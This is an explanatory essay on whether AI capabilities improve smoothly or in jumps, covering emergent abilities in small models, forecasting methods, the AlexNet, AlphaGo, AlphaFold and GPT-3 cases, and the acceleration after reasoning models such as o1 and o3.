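Suppose the chance that a training run learns some skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. If a developer trains one model at each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by two successes, which would look like a threshold at the third size. But another developer training models at the same four sizes would have only a 23% chance of seeing the same sequence.

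The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. They also found a real threshold, with highly successful runs appearing abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. These models were well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

To test language models, the researchers took two small versions of the open model Qwen2.5, replaced the weights in the final layers with random values, and trained the models further on different mixes of news and exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mix. With 10% exam questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into one group that couldn't give valid answers and another that did at least as well as guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models did about as well as guessing or better. This method takes less compute than training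 80 models from scratch, but only approximates it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism behind sudden gains. They used Pythia, a family of open models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a test of repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. In the runs they examined closely, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between consecutive saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

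Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one. The earlier copy gained most of the missing ability, so it could evidently do the rest of the task already and only needed to attend to the right tokens. This is some of the best evidence that one missing piece can keep a model from having an ability. But the models were tiny by 2026 standards, and each main test used a single prompt. It remains unclear how much the abilities of frontier models depend on luck, because training many copies of one would cost far too much.

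### Predicting abilities before they appear

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of an ability in models that seemed to lack it. They let a model try each question up to 100,000 times and counted how many attempts it needed. If a model first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt, its estimated success rate is 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest model's score at writing code to within 0.05% of the actual score.

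The forecast covered only a small increase in model size. The series included a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest model was at most 1.6 times as big as the next largest. Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion, so the largest model used at most about 2.6 times the compute. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small gains. On some tasks, performance rose smoothly but faster than the usual formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call *accelerated emergence*. They rejected multi-step reasoning as the explanation and suspect that several internal mechanisms are involved.

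Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a different early sign. When they gave models extra training on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the models could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to almost no examples to estimate when models would gain the ability without extra training. On four benchmarks, their estimate of the loss at which models gain the ability was off by less than 0.1. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability would appear. They also confirmed that on MMLU and another multiple-choice benchmark, the threshold remains when performance is measured with a continuous score based on probabilities.

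Ruan and colleagues take a third approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Snell and colleagues describe it as using correlations between many families of models to make better predictions. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

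### What each side can claim

When a score stays at zero and then rises, there is no usable past rate of progress, so nobody can calculate how many years of progress at that rate the jump represents. The same models may be exactly on trend on a finer measure, such as the loss per token in the table above.

A sudden gain on one task also has little effect on general capability. If an index is the simple average of 40 tests and a new model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the index rises by only 2.5 points. A jump in general capability would require many abilities to appear together. Du and colleagues found a hint of this, as scores on exam questions and word problems in two languages all began to improve at about the same loss. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite that result. But scores rose gradually after that threshold, and the models had been improving on eight other datasets all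 along.

The sum-of-skills theory makes a late, general leap less likely. If models learn the most-used skills first, a skill that most tasks depend on should arrive early, and the skills that arrive late should be narrow. A general leap could come late only if the missing skill helped little in predicting text but was useful for almost everything else. Research judgement might be such a skill, because people seldom write down how they choose what to work on.

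Schaeffer's arithmetic and Hu's forecasts both fit Christiano's claim that worse versions of an ability come first. The smooth loss curve supports his claim much less, because loss can fall smoothly even if a particular skill improves abruptly. The curve also fits Yudkowsky's view that one quantity can progress smoothly while people are watching others.

For the same reason, a smooth loss curve doesn't show that anyone can foresee dangerous abilities. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps. Evaluators who count only completed attacks might see the success rate rise from 11% to 60% between two models, although the rate at each step rose only from 80% to 95%. Evaluators who test each step would have more warning, but they must know which steps to test, and a model may stay at chance on one of them until it crosses a threshold. Snell and colleagues' method could help predict that threshold, but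 its longest successful forecasts covered a fourfold increase in compute. A developer who uses ten times as much compute for each new model would go well beyond that range in one generation.

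## Did AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold break their trends?

People who expect a leap in AI often point to single systems that astonished experts, such as AlexNet in image recognition, AlphaGo in the board game Go and AlphaFold in biology. All three fields already had performance scores when these systems appeared, so we can estimate how far ahead of trend each one was.

### AlexNet

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs and get five guesses at each. The winning program had failed on 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet failed on 16.4%. The second-placed team failed on 26.2%, according to AI Museum, so without AlexNet the best result would have been slightly worse than in 2011.

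The error rate fell 9.4 points in one year. At the old rate of 2.4 points a year, that would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, but gets four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers these two scales more plausible, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. AlexNet doesn't reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold on any of the three scales.

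These estimates depend on a trend with only two points. The jump would have been nearly eight years instead of three if the 2011 winner had failed on 27% of the images, and just over one year if it had failed on 24.6%.

The winning error rate kept falling after 2012, to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In relative terms, it fell by 9% in 2011, then by 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. AlexNet therefore looks like a small jump at the start of a large trend break.

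Networks of AlexNet's kind had existed since the 1980s. The new step was training a large one on graphics chips with over a million labelled images. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, most researchers had been working with tiny amounts of data, and few paid attention to ImageNet in its first years. This fits both Christiano's claim that surprises come where people have invested little and Yudkowsky's claim that a small team can succeed with an approach that everyone else has undervalued.

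AlexNet's lead lasted a year because rivals quickly adopted its approach. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the compute needed to match AlexNet then halved every 16 months, a 44-fold reduction in total.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. Many people said it had arrived a decade early, and Yudkowsky agreed at the time.

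The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote the day before the match with Lee, compares versions of AlphaGo on different hardware. The smallest, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was rated about 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest established programs. The largest, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, was rated well above 3000.

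AlphaGo at full size was at least 800 Elo points ahead of the older programs. Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year for three decades. If a rank is worth 100 to 150 Elo points, AlphaGo made roughly five to eight years of progress at once. The size of the jump also depends on the scale. An 800-point lead means 100 to 1 odds of winning, so on a graph of odds, the older programs' progress would look almost flat and AlphaGo's would rise steeply.

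AlphaGo's jump over earlier programs mostly disappears when they are compared on similar hardware. Brundage thought that AlphaGo was probably still better, but couldn't tell by how much. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) observes that AlphaGo's rating rose only linearly or more slowly as its hardware grew exponentially. Going from one graphics chip to 280 takes about eight doublings. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a hobbyist would have needed sixteen years to get the increase that DeepMind got at once by spending more.

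DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier Go teams. Its main idea, using deep neural networks, was more widely shared. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* says that Go programmers began considering such networks late in 2014. One or two people at Facebook used them to gain two or three ranks within months, and Zen briefly reached an even higher rank. But DeepMind's version was unusually good. Brundage notes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without the tree search they relied on to look ahead.

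Forecasts of the result varied widely. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, and a forecast made in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade, but Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, said five years at most. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but not obviously ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

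Such an adjustment explains the jump but doesn't remove it. Go players in 2016 still faced a much stronger program, whatever resources had gone into it. Brundage also thought that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, when hardware was cheaper, the same method might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. An idea that arrives late can therefore cause a bigger jump, because the computing power to exploit it already exists. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be an extreme case of this.

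AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Brundage wrote that people should consider its techniques more general if a program could do as well by playing only against itself, or if the same techniques worked in other games. Both happened in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and AlphaZero used the same approach for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

In a 100-game match against the leading chess program, Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, by Grace's 2013 estimate, so the lead was worth roughly two years of progress. Critics objected that the match conditions had favoured AlphaZero.

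AlphaZero was more unusual in mastering three games with one method. AI Impacts lists this as an argument for expecting jumps, but asks whether anyone had previously tried hard to improve on that measure. It says it has not investigated this. Rivals took about two years to catch up in Go. In 2018, Facebook released an open program, based on AlphaZero's method, that beat top professionals.

### AlphaFold

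A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, predicting structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts in the right place. DeepMind (2020) says a score of around 90 is informally considered competitive with experiments.

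Progress had begun to speed up before DeepMind entered. Many methods for predicting a protein's structure first predict which amino acids end up close together. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that the precision of these predictions stayed at about 20% for years, then rose to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups did about equally well.

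DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the CASP13 contest in 2018. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that it made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress at the recent average rate. That is about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of trend. The second-best group was almost exactly on trend. AlQuraishi, who had also competed, attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple new ideas and half to engineering. He also suggested that academics might have produced much of the same gain by 2020, because two groups, working in secret from each other, had each found half of what was needed.

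In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on all proteins and 87 on the hardest ones, which have no known relatives to use as templates. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the best earlier scores at around 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. Those figures appear to be for the hardest proteins, so the comparable 2020 score is 87. If the 2018 score is taken as 59, progress sped up from 9.5 points a year to 14, which put AlphaFold 2 about one year ahead of trend. If the trend is instead measured by how quickly the gap to a perfect score of 100 halves, AlphaFold 2 was about four years ahead.

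Both estimates use a trend that the first AlphaFold had already made steeper. Using the trend from 1994 to 2016, before AlphaFold, gives a far larger jump. According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best median score for all proteins was 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, then stopped rising. If it was still 60 in 2016, it had risen by 0.6 points a year. At that rate, reaching 92.4 would have taken 55 years, but the two AlphaFolds took four. The proteins change from one contest to the next, however, so prediction methods may have improved somewhat even while the score stayed flat.

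AlphaFold 2 came seven to nine years earlier than one expert had forecast. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and didn't expect most proteins to score above 90 until the late 2020s. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) calls AlexNet incremental by comparison, and likens AlphaFold 2 to having 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. The organisers found that year's proteins harder than those in the previous few contests, though AlQuraishi had worried that they might have been unusually easy.

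On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 was about 25 points ahead of the next-best predictions. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that it scored 244.0 in the official ranking, which adds up how far each group beat the average, while the runner-up scored 90.8. Other groups scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

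This result is harder to attribute to hardware. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, which AlQuraishi considered a lot for a university but not surprising for this type of problem. Jumper and colleagues describe the system as entirely different from the 2018 version. The new system worked directly from the sequences of related proteins instead of from a statistical summary of them, and DeepMind trained all its parts together to produce a final structure.

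Rivals passed the first AlphaFold within two years, and some released their improved methods publicly. AlphaFold 2 was harder to match, even though DeepMind published its code in 2021. The Decoder reports that AlphaFold dominated the 2022 contest without DeepMind taking part. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 73 in an automated comparison that year, against 61.6 for Meta's ESMFold.

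In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky named AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as advances that had surprised people who believed Hanson. Christiano replied that AlphaGo was very unsurprising and that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. AlphaFold 2 is the hardest of the three to reconcile with Christiano's view. He could fairly say that the field had little commercial money, and AlQuraishi had criticised drug companies for not investing in it. But 97 research groups competed in 2020, and scientists had been competing on the same measure for 26 years.

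### The transformer and GPT-3

In language modelling, method and scale are hard to separate. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It raised the best English-to-German translation score from 26.4 to 28.4 on a 100-point scale, and the English-to-French score by half a point. These gains were good but not revolutionary. The larger benefit was that developers could spread a transformer's training over many chips, so the biggest gains came later, when they spent more on training.

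OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Over the next year, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft built models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, so the largest language models grew about elevenfold. GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2, followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Microsoft's model, which was three and a half months old. That put GPT-3 about eight months ahead of the trend in model size.

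This measures what OpenAI put into GPT-3 rather than what the model could do. GPT-3's prediction error was close to the existing scaling law for its compute, but its ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt surprised many people. AI21 Labs released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 15 months later.

### Why famous cases mislead

AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold are famous because they surprised people, so they can't show how often AI progress jumps. Suppose researchers follow 200 benchmarks, each has one new record a year, and 1% of the records are several years ahead of trend. After ten years there would be 20 jumps that people write about and 1,980 ordinary records that get little attention.

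AI Impacts has the same problem with its wider collection of technologies, because it chose 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them, but only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were clear jumps of a century or more. It regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies.

But selection doesn't explain away the jumps that did happen. AI Impacts said it would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. AlphaFold 2's jump was clearly on such a measure. It equaled one to four years of progress on the recent trend but decades on the older one, so whether it was substantial depends on which trend is the baseline.

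A more serious objection is that all of these systems except the language models were narrow. AlphaFold 2, for example, only predicts protein structures. Brundage wrote in 2016 that researchers were finding general ways to build narrow systems, which need not bring them much closer to building general ones.

| System | Change | Jump, in years of earlier progress | What was new | How long rivals took |
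|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet error from 25.8% to 16.4% | 3, 4 or 6, depending on the scale | Large dataset and graphics chips for an old idea | 1 year |
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | At least 800 Elo points | About 5 to 8; much less on equal hardware | Much more hardware and staff, better use of neural networks | About 2 years |
| AlphaZero in chess (2017) | About 100 Elo points | About 2 | Learning only from self-play, with heavy computing | Not estimated |
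| AlphaFold (2018) | 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one | 1.6 | New ideas and engineering in equal parts | Under 2 years |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Hardest proteins from just under 60 to 87 | About 1 or 4 on the recent trend; about 50 for both AlphaFolds on the older one | New design, industrial computing | More than 2 years without using AlphaFold 2 itself |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Model size from 17 to 175 billion parameters | About 8 months in size; little or none relative to compute | Mostly money | About 15 months |

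AI sometimes jumps ahead of its trend by a few years. The jumps in image recognition, Go and protein folding came when a team brought far more computing power or a better design to a field where others had spent little. That supports Christiano's explanation, though AlphaFold 2 shows that a jump can still happen after decades of effort by many capable groups. None of these cases comes close to the system Yudkowsky describes, which leaps ahead at almost everything.

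A jump of a few years' progress would still be large at the current pace. The ECI has recently risen about 16 points a year, so a four-year jump would be about 64 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2.

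## Were reasoning models a jump or a faster slope?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Several forecasting groups now treat its release as the start of faster AI progress. METR's time horizons and the ECI both cover the years before and after the release, so they can show whether progress jumped, sped up or did both.

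### A second way to spend compute

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so if it answers immediately, it does about as much calculation for a hard problem as for an easy one. When it writes out its working first, it does more calculation with each extra token and can build on what it has already written. Researchers call this working a *chain of thought*. By 2022, they knew that prompting a model to produce one improved its answers, but models often made an early mistake and never went back to it.

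In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one wasn't working. These skills help a model get more out of a longer chain of thought.

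OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, and its later model o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. The improvement from 74% to 93% required only more computation at the time of use, with no further training of o1.

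OpenAI also published a graph of o1's accuracy against the logarithm of its inference-time compute, and the points lie close to a straight line. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord read the graph as showing a rise from about 20% to about 80% for a hundredfold increase. That gives

accuracy ≈ 20% + 30% × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

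Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 30 points, so going from 50% to 80% takes ten times as much additional compute as going from 20% to 50%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that a logarithmic axis makes this pattern look like healthy, steady progress.

More reinforcement learning also raised o1's accuracy, and it was cheap at first. Developers had been improving models mainly through larger pre-training runs, in which a model learns to predict text, and those runs were already very expensive. If the reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, a developer can do ten times as much of it and raise the total training bill by only 9%. Another tenfold increase would bring the bill to about twice the original.

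### How far ahead of trend was o1?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes ECI scores and time horizons for the models released around this time. The time horizons come from METR's older set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | ECI | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | No | 132.3 | – |
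| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.2 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | No | 134.1 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.3 | 27 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | 137 |

Before the first reasoning models, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest ECI score. The full version of o1 came out 207 days after it and scored 10 points more. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.2 years, so o1 was seven or eight months ahead of trend. Part of the gain had already come in September with o1-mini, a smaller model that scored 136.4. There had also been a jump of about five months without reasoning training, when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4 points more than GPT-4o, released 11 days earlier.

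Time horizons show even less of a jump. They slightly more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and o1 in December. This took 180 days, compared with 210 at METR's long-run rate, so o1 was a month early. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, came out six weeks after o1-preview and had a longer horizon. The uncertainty is large, though, with a range of 18 to 84 minutes for o1's horizon.

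o1 looks much more impressive beside OpenAI's other models. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 129.8, which is 12.5 points less than o1 four weeks later, or a year and a half of progress at the old rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the benefit of reasoning on three science and mathematics tests at the equivalent of ten times as much training compute. Since training compute had been growing three- to fourfold a year, that is roughly two years' growth. These comparisons measure what reasoning adds to a model. The frontier moved less because other companies' ordinary models were already ahead of GPT-4o.

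### The break in the trend

To look for a change of slope, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The two lines fitted better than a single line even after allowing for their extra flexibility, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a curve that steepens gradually.

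Epoch AI's estimated date for the change in slope, April, is five months before o1-preview's release in September, and the 90% range ends in August. The estimate could be early because the fit requires the two trend lines to meet. Suppose the index rose by 8.3 points a year until o1-preview appeared, gained 3 points at once, and then rose by 15.5 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards from the jump, the 3-point gap between the lines shrinks by about 7 points a year, so they meet five months earlier, in April. The early date is therefore compatible with a small jump in September followed by a faster slope.

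The acceleration may also have begun before o1. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that the most likely cause is reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO, published in 2024, and would accept a start date as late as mid-2024. Epoch AI, however, estimates that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024, just after o1-preview.

METR found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). *METR Time Horizons* uses a doubling time of three and a half months, which gives its lower figure of tenfold a year.

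The choice of tasks affects these rates considerably. When METR revised its tasks, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The revision alone shortens the doubling time between those two models from 187 days to 148. One of METR's main researchers has warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. The speed-up since 2024 still appears with both sets of tasks, and the older set gives a doubling time of 109 days for that period.

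Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most direct test, because it allows for both a jump and a change of slope. It compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicts later results. For the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted the later results nearly as well.

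On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a break. The three measures on which progress accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so they aren't evidence that AI improved equally quickly at work that is hard to check.

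The new slope soon mattered more than the initial jump. Extending Epoch AI's earlier trend line from April 2024 to November 2025 would have given a forecast about 11 points too low. That gap equals 1.4 years of progress at the old rate and is roughly twice o1's lead over the trend.

### o3 and the ARC puzzles

The best case for a jump came in December 2024 from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written by Chollet, reports that OpenAI's models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A preview of o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet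 called this a "surprising and important step-function increase".

At a rate of 5 points every four years, going from 5% to o3's 75.7% would have taken more than 56 years. No other result from the reasoning models shows a jump close to that size. But the trend leaves out o1, which had reached 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. It also leaves out developer Jeremy Berman's system, which scored 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search through possible programs. o3 scored about 23 points higher than the best earlier system of any kind. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not test how much this helped.

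ARC Prize's latest estimates put the cost at $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each. These estimates have changed a great deal because they depend on which model's prices ARC Prize applies. The lower-cost figure started at around $20 and rose to $200 in early 2025, as Ord (2025) pointed out. Between the two scores, each tenfold increase in compute added only about 5 points, though there was also less room left for improvement.

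o3's lead in general ability was much smaller than its ARC-AGI-1 score suggested. The version OpenAI released in April 2025, which differed from the preview, scored 4.5 points higher on the ECI than o1 had four months earlier. The new trend predicted a gain of about 5. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in March 2025, o3 would have scored only about 4% in a low-compute setting, according to an estimate in Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*.

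### Was it a new idea?

People who expect continuity can point to a long build-up. Researchers had been prompting models for chains of thought since 2022, and reinforcement learning had already been used to train AlphaZero. Chollet recalls that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hinted in June 2023 at combining language models with AlphaZero-style search, and says the work had been "a long time coming". There was also a weaker version of o1, o1-preview, which solved 45% of the AIME problems, a score between those of GPT-4o and the full o1.

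Rivals also caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview and one month after o1. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the ECI and 3 points lower than o1. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, but DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO, their own reinforcement learning method, before o1 came out. At least one other company therefore had access to the main ingredients.

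The case for discontinuity is that the old trend gave no reason to expect a faster one. Chollet argued that nobody could have reached o3's score by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that progress now depended on new ideas. If he is right, extrapolating from larger pre-training runs would have missed the most important development of 2024. Even afterward, forecasters were slow to rely on the new pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, only slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Within about a month, the forecaster considered this too low.

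Reasoning models fit Christiano's expectation that a worse version comes first and competitors soon follow. They also show that a forecast can fail even when both happen, because progress sped up across the whole frontier within months.

### A model with two curves

If new methods produce the growth, it may stop when they run out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that a model's time horizon is the product of two things:

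horizon = base ability × (1 + gain from reasoning)

Base ability and the reasoning multiplier each follow an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off. Suppose base ability has stalled at 20 minutes while better reasoning raises the multiplier from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The horizon still doubles each time, from 20 minutes to 40, 80 and 160, so its growth looks like an unbroken exponential. When the multiplier stalls too, growth ends unless somebody finds a third component.

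Ge and colleagues fitted this to METR's results for 15 leading models. They estimated that growth in base ability peaked in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons and found that growth had already peaked by June 2025.

Later results contradict the single S-curve. The curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the point of fastest growth. The best horizons around June 2025 were roughly 90 to 110 minutes, which puts the ceiling at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in Ge and colleagues' data, had a horizon of nearly five hours on the same tasks in November 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected an error that had put it at 14.5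 hours.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its predictions up to July 2026 nearly match the old exponential trend, and both were too low. Doubling Claude Opus 4.5's horizon every 196 days gives less than nine hours by April 2026. Globaia reports a METR figure of roughly 17 hours for that month, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. For the same reason, METR's tasks can't show whether horizons flattened after July. The ECI kept rising and reached a record 174 in November. Ge and colleagues predict a slowdown only if there is no new breakthrough, so they could reply that one had arrived. Unless they say in advance what counts as a breakthrough, continued growth can't refute the model.

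The assumption that base ability has levelled off looks doubtful. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure models' task-completion time horizon without any chain of thought. That horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. An average over seven years could hide a recent slowdown, but the result gives no sign that base ability stopped improving in 2024.

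Ge and colleagues tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. They present it only as a plausible alternative, and say that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

### A one-time gain?

Another argument for a slowdown is that developers could multiply reinforcement learning every few months while it was a tiny part of the training budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. About 15% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute already went to reasoning, by Epoch AI's estimates, so a tenfold increase in that part would have more than doubled the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* discusses evidence that o3's reasoning training used ten times as much compute as o1's, and no developer could keep up such increases for long.

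*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that the old pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Two years of faster doubling would make horizons about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend, putting them about two years ahead. On a graph covering several decades, this would look like a jump, even though it consisted of many ordinary steps.

Time horizons at an 80% success rate provide some evidence of a slowdown. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* observed that they rose steeply until o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below at 80%. The ECI is evidence against a slowdown. It rose 24 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and November 2026, or about 19 points a year, although changes to the index may explain part of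 that. Gains from other sources, including AI's help with research, could also hide a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

Ord thinks most of the benefit comes from longer chains of thought, which users must pay for every time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. He estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote equally long answers, and how much it then gained from writing longer ones.

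| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

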